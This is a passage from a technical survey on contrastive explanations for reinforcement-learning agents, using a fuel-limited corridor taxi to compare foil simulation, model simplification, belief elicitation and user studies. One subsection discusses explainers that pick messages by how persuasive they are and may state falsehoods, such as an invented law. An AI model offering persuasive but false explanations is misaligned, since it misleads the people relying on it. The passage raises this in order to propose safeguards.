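If the corridor taxi's owner knows the fuel rule and the fuel level but hasn't compared them with the length of the trip, model reconciliation has nothing to correct, and more detail about the taxi could make the problem harder to see. The explainer can instead show the owner what would happen on the direct trip, or simplify the task until the owner can see why the trip fails.

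### Comparing what would happen

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) simulate both the agent's policy and the stakeholder's foil, then report how the results differ. Classifiers first translate raw states into concepts people use, such as "next to a wall". They also translate the results of actions into outcomes such as "in a trap", which the designer can mark as good or bad. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with traps and a monster, and a user asks why it moves up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

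To simulate the foil, the program needs a policy that follows the user's suggestion. It adds a bonus $Q_I$ to the agent's own action values $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus fades with distance from the state in question, so the simulated agent follows the suggestion at first and then returns to its own policy. The program learns $Q_I$ by giving the suggested action $a_f$ in each simulated state $s_i$ a reward of

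$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\,w(s_i)\,\bigl[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\bigr](1+\epsilon)$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's own action, $w$ is the weight that fades with distance, $\gamma_f$ is a separate discount factor for the bonus and $\epsilon$ is a small margin.

This formula would not work in the corridor. It compares immediate rewards, and "left" and "right" both give a reward of −1, so the bonus would be zero and both simulations would show the taxi going left. The researchers want the suggested action to rank above the agent's own, and here the bonus must be more than 31 for that to happen. An explainer could calculate the required bonus from the action values instead.

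With a large enough bonus, the two simulations run as follows:

| After | Taxi's own policy | Owner's direct trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 actions | In cell 1 with 5 units of fuel, passenger waiting | In cell 3 with an empty tank, passenger aboard |
| 6 actions | In cell 3 with 3 units of fuel, passenger aboard | Stranded in cell 3 |
| 9 actions | Passenger delivered | Stranded in cell 3 |

The explanation lists the outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other. If the simulation stopped after 3 actions, the owner's plan would look better, so it should run until at least one policy finishes the task.

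The researchers showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations and asked which one in each pair helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations that covered a whole policy and gave plenty of information. The survey didn't test whether the explanations improved their understanding of the agent.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows the two futures side by side. Its program, COViz, makes the agent take a different action once and then follow its own policy for a few steps. People used it to work out what simulated drivers valued, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. They did best when they also saw the agent's expected reward broken down by type. By default, the alternative is the agent's second-best action. In the corridor, that would be a wasted action such as trying to refuel in cell 1, because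 the taxi could still go left afterwards, so the explainer would have to enter "right" instead.

Seeing an alternative course of action isn't always enough for people to diagnose and correct an agent's failures. *ACTER* (2024) tested this with 60 non-experts. Those who saw which actions would have prevented a failure did no better than those who saw only which earlier action to change. The paper notes that the task required reasoning about long chains of events.

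Comparisons also give people more to keep in mind. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) had about 50 people predict an agent's moves in a maze. Participants used either a complete description of the agent's policy or one that referred back to a simple rule they had memorised. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the ones that relied on the rule, and no worse when they were longer.

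A simulation also covers only one foil at a time. After seeing the direct trip fail, the owner could suggest another plan that skips the station, and the explainer would have to start again.

### A smaller problem with the same answer

In their 2025 paper on model simplification, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan and colleagues look for a smaller model in which a person can see that every such plan fails. For the robot chef that can't bake a cake, the explainer makes the problem easier in four ways:

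1. It leaves out facts, including those about movement. In the full model, mixing produces batter with probability 1/2, batter with bubbles with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing. Ignoring the bubbles gives batter with probability 3/4.
2. It lets the robot choose among the possible outcomes, so mixing can always succeed.
3. It replaces the goal of baking a cake with the goal of making batter, which every cake needs.
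4. It removes actions the robot could never take, such as using an industrial mixer, which requires being in a cake factory.

Even in this easy version, the robot can't make batter without a whisk.

The conclusion that the explainer has to establish is the explanatory criterion, written $\kappa$. It is a limit on cost or on the probability of success that no policy in the model can beat. For the chef, $\kappa$ is that every policy has zero probability of producing a cake. The paper then defines $\text{Comp}(M, \kappa)$ as the time a reasoner needs to establish whether $\kappa$ holds in model $M$, or infinity if the reasoner can't do it at all. With subscripts for the system and the human, the main definitions are:

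- There is an inferential gap if $\text{Comp}_{sys}(M,\kappa) \ne \text{Comp}_H(M,\kappa)$. The paper is mostly about cases where the human needs longer.
- A transform $T$ is simplifying if $\text{Comp}_H(T(M),\kappa) < \text{Comp}_H(M,\kappa)$.
- It is sound for $\kappa$ if, whenever $\kappa$ holds in $T(M)$, it also holds in $M$. It is universally sound if this is true of every criterion.

The best explanation is the model with the lowest $\text{Comp}_H$ among those that universally sound transforms can produce and in which $\kappa$ still holds. The explainer presents this model with the criterion and a "witness", such as a sample run in which the chef gets stuck at the mixing step.

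No one can yet calculate $\text{Comp}_H$ for a real person, so the researchers use a solver's running time and the size of the model's description as substitutes. Psychology may eventually provide a better measure. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) proposed that people weigh the usefulness of a detail against the effort of considering it, and this theory predicted which obstacles in a maze they noticed and remembered. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the theory to estimate what a person is overlooking. For example, a driver who thinks only about the car they are overtaking may crash into another one.

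### Three kinds of question

Sreedharan and colleagues reduce all contrastive questions about a random task to three types:

| Question | What the explainer must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it cost so much? | No policy costs less than a given amount | No delivery in the corridor takes fewer than 9 actions |
| Why is it impossible? | No policy has any chance of reaching the goal | No policy delivers the passenger without refuelling |
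| Why isn't success more likely? | No policy succeeds with more than a given probability | No taxi that drives onto the ice delivers with a probability above 0.8 |

The limit can come from the stakeholder's question, as in "why can't it be done in an hour?", or from the agent's own policy when the stakeholder proposes an alternative. To address a particular group of foils, the explainer can use a model that allows only those policies. The probability of success takes priority over cost, so the explainer first looks for a difference in that probability.

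The second type is a special case of the third, with the limit set at zero. The paper keeps it separate because people who aren't used to probabilities can ask it naturally, and because more simplifications are useful for answering it.

The framework assumes that the agent plans optimally in a task with a goal and no negative costs, but a learned policy may not be optimal. If a badly trained taxi took 15 actions to deliver its passenger when fewer would do, the claim that no policy takes fewer than 15 would be false, and it would not hold in any sound simplification of the model. The explainer's search would fail, which would suggest that the stakeholder was right to object.

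### Which simplifications are sound

All four of the chef's simplifications are sound because they never make the task harder. If $J^*$ is the lowest expected cost from the starting state and $P^*$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal, then

$$J^*(T(M)) \le J^*(M) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P^*(T(M)) \ge P^*(M)$$

A goal that is out of reach in the easier model must therefore be out of reach in the real one.

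| Simplification | Why the task gets no harder | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Delete facts | Any requirement that mentions them disappears. Outcomes that become identical merge, adding their probabilities and keeping the lowest cost | All three |
| Make each outcome a separate action | Any run that could succeed by luck becomes a plan the agent can choose | Cost and impossibility |
| Replace the goal with a necessary subgoal | Every successful run reaches the subgoal on the way, so reaching it costs no more and is at least as likely | All three |
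| Remove actions and facts that can never come up | The agent couldn't have used them | All three |

(The paper's definition and lemma for subgoals print the inequality for probability the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

Making each outcome a separate action is also sound for the third type of question, but rarely useful. Once the agent can choose the outcome, its best probability of success is either 0 or 1. The taxi that drives onto the ice would always get across, so the model couldn't show why its chance of crossing is only 0.8.

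Some transforms that suit a search for the stakeholder's mistake are unsound here. Finkelstein and colleagues merge states by averaging them. With equal weights on all the fuel levels, the shortest trip in the merged corridor takes about 6.7 actions. This would seem to prove that every trip takes at least 6.5, but a taxi with 4 units of fuel needs only 6. Keeping only the most likely outcome causes a similar problem. If the ice held 30 per cent of the time, crossing would be impossible in the simplified model.

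Soundness guarantees only conclusions about what the agent can't do. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that it also keeps users from trusting the system too much. This seems too strong, since each of these models makes the task look at least as easy as it is. Someone who took the chef's simplified model literally might expect the chef never to slip. The paper does require the explainer to label each model as a simplification.

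### The direct trip, using only position and fuel

The corridor taxi's owner asks why it doesn't drive straight to the passenger and then to her destination. The criterion is that no policy can deliver her without refuelling, so the explainer starts by removing the "refuel" action. Removing it covers every plan that skips refuelling, including ones the owner hasn't thought of.

The explainer could then try every combination of simplifications, but their number grows exponentially and each one requires solving a planning problem. The paper's faster method, stratified search, gives priority to deleting facts, because each true-or-false fact it leaves out halves the number of states. It works as follows:

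1. Start with a model that contains only the facts in the goal.
2. If the criterion doesn't hold, add facts back, trying smaller sets before larger ones.
3. Among the smallest sets for which it holds, choose the model that takes the least effort by the chosen measure.
4. Try making each outcome a separate action, then a subgoal, then removing whatever can't come up. Keep each change only if the criterion still holds.

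The corridor's goal is that the passenger has been delivered. Treating position and fuel as single features, the search gives:

| Features added to the goal | Can the taxi deliver without refuelling? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Position | Yes |
| Fuel | Yes |
| Whether the passenger is aboard | Yes |
| Position, and whether she is aboard | Yes |
| Fuel, and whether she is aboard | Yes |
| Position and fuel | No |

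If the model leaves out position, the taxi can drop the passenger off without going anywhere. If it leaves out fuel, the taxi can drive any distance. The failure appears only when the model includes both, and the explainer never has to mention picking the passenger up.

The corridor has no randomness, so separating the outcomes changes nothing. A useful subgoal is for the taxi to be in cell 5, since every delivery ends there. Keeping only position and fuel reduces the full model's 84 pre-delivery states to 42. The taxi can reach only five of those without refuelling: cell 1 with 2 units, cells 0 and 2 with 1 unit, and cells 1 and 3 with an empty tank. The paper's own pruning method is fast but coarser, and would leave more states. The explainer can now tell the owner that the taxi has fuel for two moves and her destination is four moves away. The witness is the run from cell 1 to cell 3,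 where the tank is empty.

Deleting fuel as well would simplify the model further, but the taxi would then reach cell 5 in four moves and the direct trip would succeed. The transform search of Finkelstein and colleagues looks for this result because it identifies fuel as the reason for the surprise. A simplified explanation has to keep fuel, because without it the model would no longer contain the reason the trip fails.

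The two methods can still be combined. Simplifying never makes the task harder, so if the direct trip succeeds in a model without fuel, it also succeeds in every simpler model without fuel. Any simplified model that explains the failure must therefore include fuel. The explainer can use the transform search to find which features to keep, then simplify away as much of the rest as possible.

A question about how long a trip takes may need more detail. With refuelling allowed, the shortest trip to cell 5 takes 7 actions in the model with position and fuel. This is enough to explain why the trip takes longer than the 6 actions the owner expected. But the real trip takes 9 actions, and to show that 8 are too few, the explainer has to add the pick-up and drop-off back to the model.

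### Finding the subgoal where a plan fails

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) uses subgoals to explain failures in systems with continuous quantities, such as a battery's charge. The program first lists every path to the goal up to a set length, ignoring the battery. It then finds the longest sequence of places that all the paths visit in the same order. Finally, it checks whether the agent can reach each place in turn with the battery taken into account, and gives the first unreachable place as the explanation.

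In one example, a rover has to collect soil and rock before driving to its base. Every path goes through the same seven cells in the same order, and with 10 units of charge the rover can't reach the sixth cell. In the corridor without refuelling, cell 4 would be the first unreachable place.

The method needs places that every path shares. In two of the six kinds of problem tested, the only such places were the start and the goal, so the explanation was only that the goal could not be reached. Listing the paths can also take a lot of memory. For the rover, raising the limit from 12 to 20 steps increased the number of paths from 3 to 34,361.

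*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) takes a more flexible approach by having a language model write the simplified model from a detailed one and a stated purpose. An explainer would have to check separately that the simplified model is sound.

### Results with solvers and with people

Sreedharan and colleagues tested stratified search on 63 planning problems. The questions were why a plan costs at least 5, why no plan exists, and why success isn't certain. Sizes and times are averages, and times are in seconds.

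| Benchmark | Question | Description size, before and after | Solver time, before and after | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Cost | 67 → 25 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 97 |
| Elevators | Cost | 75 → 8 | 58 → 1.1 | 10 |
| Zenotravel | Cost | 81 → 26 | 534 → 1.3 | 11,357 |
| Bottleneck | Impossibility | 145 → 116 | 60 → 1.6 | 56 |
| Blocksworld with a limited horizon | Probability | 115 → 63 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 6,477 |
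| Drive | Probability | 422 → 51 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Probability | 77 → 19 | 54 → 0.2 | 12 |

The descriptions always got smaller, but finding the simplified model took more than three hours on Zenotravel. Description size and solving time, the two substitutes for human effort, also moved in opposite directions on Drive, where the description shrank to about an eighth of its size but the solver took twice as long. The cost questions may have been fairly easy, because a model can leave out a great deal and still be enough to show that a plan costs at least 5. A limit close to the plan's real cost would require more detail, as with the 9 actions in the corridor.

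The researchers also recruited 180 people for a timed quiz about a trip to catch a flight. Everyone read a dialogue in which a user asked why the trip couldn't be done in an hour. The answer described a model of the trip and gave one sample run. One group saw a model with all four simplifications, another saw the full model, and each of the other four groups saw a model with one simplification missing. Participants then chose from five options for speeding up the trip, two of which were right.

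| Model in the explanation | Length in characters | People counted | At least one right answer | Average time of those people | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 27 | 81% | 238 s | 85% |
| Outcomes still random | 1,805 | 27 | 85% | 281 s | 81% |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 2,274 | 27 | 89% | 370 s | 81% |
| No subgoal | 2,429 | 24 | 71% | 249 s | 67% |
| No facts deleted | 3,211 | 24 | 83% | 300 s | 67% |
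| Full model | 4,596 | 21 | 86% | 394 s | 90% |

People took about 40 per cent less time on average with the simplified model than with the full one (p = 0.0004), but they weren't clearly more accurate. The paper describes a drastic drop in correct answers, from 22 people with the simplified model to 18 with the full one. But the researchers excluded nine of the 30 people in the full-model group, and only three in the other, for running out of time or failing a check that they had read the instructions. Among those who remained, a slightly higher share of the full-model group answered correctly. Some of the people excluded from that group may have run out of time because their text was longer, and excluding them would make the full model look better than it was.

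Removing irrelevant actions seems to have saved the most time, and deleting facts also helped. People with no subgoal answered correctly least often, although their text was barely longer than the one with irrelevant actions left in. The researchers suggest that they struggled because they had to think through the trip as far as boarding the flight, rather than only to the terminal. The groups were small, so that difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

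The people who saw the full model were the most satisfied but also the slowest. An explainer who chose an explanation by asking people which they liked could easily pick the hardest one to use.

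## Checking whether the explanation is right

A successful search shows that the agent acts as expected after a particular change to its task. Finkelstein and colleagues call this a "plausible explanation", but it may not be the right one, because the same result can come from a different mistake by the stakeholder, from chance in training, or from a fault in the agent. An explainer can check for each of these before telling the stakeholder anything.

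### Other changes that fit

Any one of three changes makes the corridor taxi's first move go right: moves need no fuel, moves need fuel but use none up, or the 2 units in the tank count as 6. The search returns whichever it tries first, so the explainer should test the remaining changes at the same distance, then ask the stakeholder a question that distinguishes between the ones that work.

| What the stakeholder believes | Expected in cell 3, passenger aboard, empty tank | Expected in cell 1, after hearing that the tank holds 2 units |
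|---|---|---|
| Moves need no fuel | Right | Right |
| Moves need fuel but use none | It can't move | Right |
| The tank holds 6 units | It can't move | Left |

The empty-tank question separates the first belief from the other two, and the second question separates those.

Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, give conditions for a good question of this kind. Their robot questions a teammate to find out whether the teammate thinks an action has a certain precondition. It describes a starting situation and a goal, and asks for a plan or just whether one exists. The task should be solvable exactly when the action lacks the precondition, and every solution should use the action. The empty-tank question meets these conditions, because the taxi can finish the delivery only by driving right.

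The paper's own example shows how easily a question can fail to reveal what a teammate believes. The Fetch robot must have its arm tucked and its torso lowered before it drives, and the teammate may believe in both rules, one or neither. The robot asks how to get from room A to room B. The paper matches four possible plans to the four combinations of beliefs, with "crouch, tuck, move" for someone who believes in both rules. But tucking also lowers the torso, so that person would answer "tuck, move", as would someone who believes only in the arm rule. A better follow-up would start with the arm tucked and the torso raised, since of these two people, only the one who believes in both rules would lower the torso before moving.

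These questions, like menus of features, can reveal the answer. It helps to mention the empty tank among several other details, and to ask only after recording the original expectation.

Sometimes there is no mistaken belief to find. Besch and colleagues call a question a "false divergence" if it implies a difference between two models when there is none, such as a user asking why a robot can't pick up a flask that it can in fact pick up.

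### Chance in training

Retraining can change a policy even when the task stays the same, so an effect the explainer attributes to a change in the task may be due to chance. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks with each of two common algorithms, varying only the random seed. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 per cent of the agents trained with PPO failed. The usual summary, an average plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded the cluster of failures. Only about a third of the sets of results were consistent with a bell curve.

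The remedy is to retrain several agents in the unchanged task and require the change to do better than that baseline. Take a hypothetical taxi whose training is often too short for it to discover refuelling. The stakeholder expects "right" at the start, and the explainer trains 20 agents in each version of the task:

| Version of the task (hypothetical results) | Agents that go right | Probability of at least this many if the change had no effect |
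|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 of 20 | – |
| Pick up the passenger from any cell | 9 of 20 | 0.26 |
| Move without fuel | 19 of 20 | 0.00002 |

The probabilities come from one-sided Fisher exact tests. The pick-up change may well have done nothing, yet a search that trained one agent per version would accept it almost half the time. Trying many changes makes this worse. If 30 per cent of agents act as expected anyway, and the search tries 20 useless changes once each, the probability that at least one seems to work is 99.9 per cent. If only 5 per cent do, the probability is still 64 per cent. A simple correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of changes tried. With 20 changes, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the fuel rule still passes.

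The baseline agents need the same training procedure as the others. If the search starts from the old policy and trains it further in each changed task, the explainer should also train it further in the unchanged task, because the extra training alone might change its first move.

No standard number of runs is safe. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. A few runs can also agree by chance. In the tests reported in *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, three runs agreed so closely on two of the tasks that 20 runs gave a wider confidence interval. An explainer with little computing time can run each version once and repeat only the promising ones, though this risks discarding the right change because its only run failed. At ten minutes a run, 20 runs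 of one candidate and 20 of the baseline take under seven hours.

### Changes the explanation doesn't need

If the search returns several changes, the explainer should undo each one in turn and retrain, to keep irrelevant changes out of the explanation. The search can return an irrelevant change because training is noisy or because it used shortcuts that skip some versions. If training were perfectly reliable, an exhaustive search that looks for the fewest changes would not return one, since it would have found the smaller set first.

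Suppose the search returns two changes, "pick up from any cell" and "move without fuel". The taxi still goes right when the ordinary pick-up rule is restored, so the first change is unnecessary. Restoring the fuel rule sends the taxi left, so the explanation has to keep the second change. For the stakeholder who thought that the passenger pays on boarding and that the taxi is impatient, undoing either change sends the taxi left, so both are necessary.

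The test can mislead when either of two changes is enough alone. If the explainer has dropped the fuel rule and also treated 2 units as 6, the taxi still goes right when either change is undone. Each change therefore looks unnecessary, but discarding both would leave no explanation. The explainer should remove one, test what remains, and then ask the stakeholder a question that shows which mistake they made.

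### Whether the agent is at fault

An explanation can pass all these checks and still suggest that a person misunderstood the task when the agent was poorly trained. Suppose the corridor taxi starts with 4 units of fuel, exactly enough for the trip. Its best first move is to go right, for a return of 14, but its training reliably produces a policy that goes left to refuel, for a return of 11. The owner knows all about fuel and expected the taxi to go right. When the explainer removes the fuel rule and retrains, every taxi goes right. "The taxi needs fuel to move" is true, but as an explanation it would wrongly suggest that the owner had overlooked something.

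To catch this error, the explainer should compare both the agent's action and the expected one with the best action in the unchanged task.

| Agent's action | Expected action | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worse | The stakeholder has a fact or a calculation wrong |
| Worse | Best | The agent's training |
| Worse | Worse | Possibly both |
| Best | Also best | None: the actions tie, and the agent took the other one |

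In a small task, value iteration finds the best action. In a larger one, the easiest test is to run the stakeholder's suggestion in the simulator. Here the direct trip earns 14 and the taxi's policy earns 11, which is enough to show that the taxi's policy is suboptimal, even if the optimal policy is unknown. If the suggestion had earned less, the taxi might still have been badly trained, because another policy could earn more than both.

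*Learning from the Test* (2026) trains challenger agents and automatically searches for situations in which a challenger outperforms the agent under test. Across five environments, the most effective type of challenger found an average of about 2,500 such situations per environment.

When the agent fails outright, another possible explanation is that the task was impossible. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use a separate planner that tries actions in the simulator to find any safe way to finish the task. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, they attribute the failure to the agent's training, its reward or its description of the state. If the planner finds nothing, they attribute it to the environment, such as a new pallet that blocks every route through a warehouse. The planner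 searches only to a limited depth, so it can miss a plan that exists. It also accepts any plan that works, so it wouldn't flag the taxi with 4 units of fuel, which delivers its passenger.

### When the reward is wrong

An agent can be optimal and still do something its owner doesn't want. Correcting the owner's beliefs might then remove the surprise without changing the unwanted behaviour. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan treat a reward as something a person writes to bring about certain outcomes, given what they believe about the task. They call a reward "human-sufficient" if every policy the person thinks the agent might choose would meet all their expectations if the task were as they believe. Such a reward is misspecified when an optimal policy in the actual task violates one of those expectations.

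Mechergui and Sreedharan's two-switch example has three states, the start and two end states. The paper assigns rewards to actions, and the agent can't act in an end state, so the reward consists of two numbers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, for pressing switch A or B. The supervisor wrongly thinks A leads to safety and so accepts a reward only if $r_A > r_B$, but only a reward with $r_B > r_A$ reliably sends the agent to the safe state. They use the example to prove that there may be no single "true" reward that suits both what the person believes about the task and the actual task.

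The example depends on rewarding the switches themselves. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the agent would press B, and the confusion about the switches would do no harm.

Since the reward may not carry over from one model to the other, their algorithm tries to recover the expectations behind it. It assumes that the person's picture of the task is known, that they expect an optimal policy, and that they want the agent to visit certain states and avoid others. It then works as follows:

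1. In the person's model, find the states that no optimal policy reaches. Any state they want the agent to avoid must be among these.
2. Find the states that every optimal policy reaches. Any state they want it to visit must be among these.
3. In the actual task, look for a policy that avoids the first set and visits the second.
4. If there isn't one, ask the person whether the agent really needs to avoid, or visit, one of the states in conflict. Update the sets and try again.

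Step 3 is a linear programme. Let $x(s,a)$ be how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted, and let each $d$ measure how far the policy falls short of one requirement. The programme solves

$$\min_{x,\,d \ge 0} \sum_i d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s_i,a) = d_i, \qquad \sum_a x(s_j,a) + d_j \ge \varepsilon$$

for each state $s_i$ to avoid and each state $s_j$ to visit. Further constraints ensure that some policy in the actual task could produce $x$. Any $d$ above zero identifies a state to ask about. (The paper prints 0 where this version has the small positive number $\varepsilon$. As printed, the second condition would always hold, and the programme would never require a visit.)

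Suppose the taxi in the corridor has 2 units of fuel and its owner doesn't know about fuel. In the owner's model, the best policy drives straight to the passenger and never enters cell 0, so the station goes on the list of states to avoid and the delivery goes on the list of states to visit. The taxi can't satisfy both, so the program has to ask the owner whether the taxi must avoid the station. If not, the owner didn't expect the visit but doesn't object to it, and telling them about the fuel is enough. If so, no explanation will resolve the conflict, and the owner needs a taxi with more fuel or a different task.

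Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with the person's model wrong about things such as obstacles or open doors. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took between 3 seconds and just under 4 minutes. On an 11-by-11 grid with a movable walkway, it asked about 14 questions, far fewer than the grid's 121 cells. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, took less than a second but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

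The comparison gives the new algorithm an advantage, because inverse reward design could not make queries. A program that had the correct answers responded to the new algorithm's queries. Real people might answer inconsistently, and an explainer rarely has an exact model of what they believe.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax that last assumption by working with a set of models the person might have. They look for bottlenecks, states that every successful route passes through. People may want the agent to visit such a state but not mention it because they think it is unavoidable. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and the agent plans a trip by metro. "The metro is faster" would explain the plan, but the tourist may have wanted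 to see the river. The agent asks about possible subgoals only if it can't achieve them all, and it chooses its questions to keep their expected cost low.

### Behaviour that seems to defy the reward

Some complaints concern a habit rather than a single choice. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10 per cent of queries. Each time, the song is a reasonable choice, so explaining one recommendation would miss the problem. They propose describing a habit with a behaviour measure, a function $m$ that takes a policy and returns a number, which is higher the more strongly the policy shows the habit. The question "why left rather than right?" becomes a question about why this measure is high:

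$$m(\pi) = \pi(\text{left} \mid s_0) - \pi(\text{right} \mid s_0)$$

Their main example is a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. In each step, the car loses 1 for a collision and earns up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. Early in training, it learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the extra speed earned more than the extra collisions lost. The speed reward from two and a half steps at full speed offsets the penalty for a collision, not counting the reward a crashed car can no longer earn. The car was following its reward, although it seemed to have failed to learn from the penalty. The designer should therefore reconsider the penalty before looking for a fault in training.

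To measure the habit, the researchers picked six situations in which the car had steered or accelerated into a crash two steps later, and averaged the probability that a policy would take the same action. They discuss how three existing methods could explain such a number: tracing it to particular training experiences, dividing it among the features the agent observes, or finding the smallest change to the policy that would lower it. They haven't implemented any of these, so for now *BXRL* offers only a precise way to state the question.

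The measure can already help with a transform search, though. An explainer can compute it for the agents retrained in the unchanged and changed tasks to see whether a change weakens the habit without eliminating it. The explainer has to choose the situations carefully, because a measure of overtaking based on a car 20 metres ahead would miss a policy that waits until the gap is 10 metres, and a policy's choices in situations it never meets may be meaningless.

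### True, or merely persuasive

An explanation can satisfy a stakeholder without being true. When the stakeholder's beliefs are unknown, the method of Sreedharan and colleagues selects messages by their predicted effect on the stakeholder's surprise. They acknowledge that the method doesn't require these messages to be true, and note its "troubling similarities" to a method for generating lies. For example, "The law requires taxis to visit the station at the start of every shift" might completely satisfy the corridor taxi's owner even if no such law exists.

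The simplest safeguard is to check every message against the task's rules before selection begins. If the rules aren't readable, the explainer can test what a message implies. For example, if a rule required the taxi to visit the station before going to the passenger, the taxi would do so even with a full tank, but the corridor taxi with a full tank drives straight to the passenger.

A true message can still give the wrong reason. Suppose a taxi needs fuel, starts with 4 units and earns a bonus of 5 the first time it refuels. It goes left to refuel because the detour returns 16 and the direct trip returns 14. The message "The taxi needs fuel to move" is true, but the taxi would still go left without that rule. Removing the bonus makes it go right. A message should therefore be true of the task, and changing the fact it describes should change what the agent does.

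Even then, the evidence is about the task and the training, and doesn't show how a particular network works. Gross and colleagues found policies that visited the same states and took the same actions but differed internally, including in the features they relied on. It is therefore safer to say "the taxi didn't have enough fuel for the trip, so going left was best" than "the taxi went left because it looked at its fuel gauge".

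### Testing with people

People's sense that they have understood an explanation is a poor test of it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, including losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify which of the four goals an agent had from an explanation of its behaviour. A random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

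| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The forecast's result came mostly from the agent that was trying to die, which people could recognise because its rewards were negative. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. How well people felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the description of the next action, more confident answers were less often right.

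Asking people to predict what the agent will do is a better test, and Narayanan and colleagues used it in their 2022 maze study of when contrastive explanations help. Participants memorised the rule of a player called Alice, who went up in one half of the maze, went down in the other, and stayed put if blocked. The descriptions they were tested on were decision trees, either complete or contrastive. Every branch of a complete tree ended in an action, while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten.

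| Size of the trees | Which was faster? | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | No clear difference (p = 0.052) | 86% | 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete (p = 0.004) | 83% | 72% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No clear difference (p = 0.68) | 84% | 92% |
| Both large | Complete (p < 0.001) | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. People also rated the small complete trees as easier than contrastive trees of any size. The researchers suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort, although 98 per cent of participants remembered it correctly when asked. They had excluded the 36 of 87 recruits who failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

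The study's trees described what the agent does everywhere and gave no reasons, so the study doesn't show that answers to "why left rather than right?" are unhelpful. It does suggest that a test should compare explanations based on transforms with short, complete accounts of the rules that matter. A complete account might work better, because an explanation based on a transform gives the stakeholder only a correction and leaves them to combine it with everything they already believed.

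No one has yet tested a transform search's explanations on people, and the 2022 experiments used a planner in place of stakeholders. A good test would give participants instructions that leave out one rule, such as the need for fuel, so that the researchers know what each person is missing. They could then record what people expect the taxi to do, run the search on those expectations, and count how often it finds the missing rule.

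After reading the explanation, participants should predict the taxi's first move in situations they haven't seen. The situations need to separate people who have understood the rule from those who have learned something simpler. In each case below, the passenger is still waiting:

| New situation | What the taxi does | Prediction of someone who still ignores fuel | Prediction of someone who thinks it always refuels first |
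|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, fuel 3 | Left | Right | Left |
| Cell 1, fuel 5 | Right | Right | Left |
| Cell 2, fuel 2 | Left | Right | Left |
| Cell 2, fuel 3 | Right | Right | Left |

Someone who understands the explanation gets all four right, and someone with either misconception gets two. If the test used only situations in which the taxi goes left, someone who believed "it always refuels first" would also get full marks.

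*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* suggests asking people to predict an agent's next action, which the explanation mustn't include, and asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In the corridor, the second question could be how much fuel the taxi would need to drive straight to the passenger from cell 1. The explanation "each move uses a unit of fuel, and the taxi has only two left" doesn't include the answer, 4 units, so people have to work it out. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* had people name the cause of a failure, which is equally easy to score. Response times are also worth recording, but they are noisy.

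The results mean little without comparison groups. One group should get no explanation, and another should get a true but irrelevant fact of about the same length, such as when the passenger pays. A third could get a false but plausible story, to test whether people rate it differently from the real explanation. The researchers should also report results for everyone who started, because a longer or harder explanation may cause more people to drop out or fail the entry questions.

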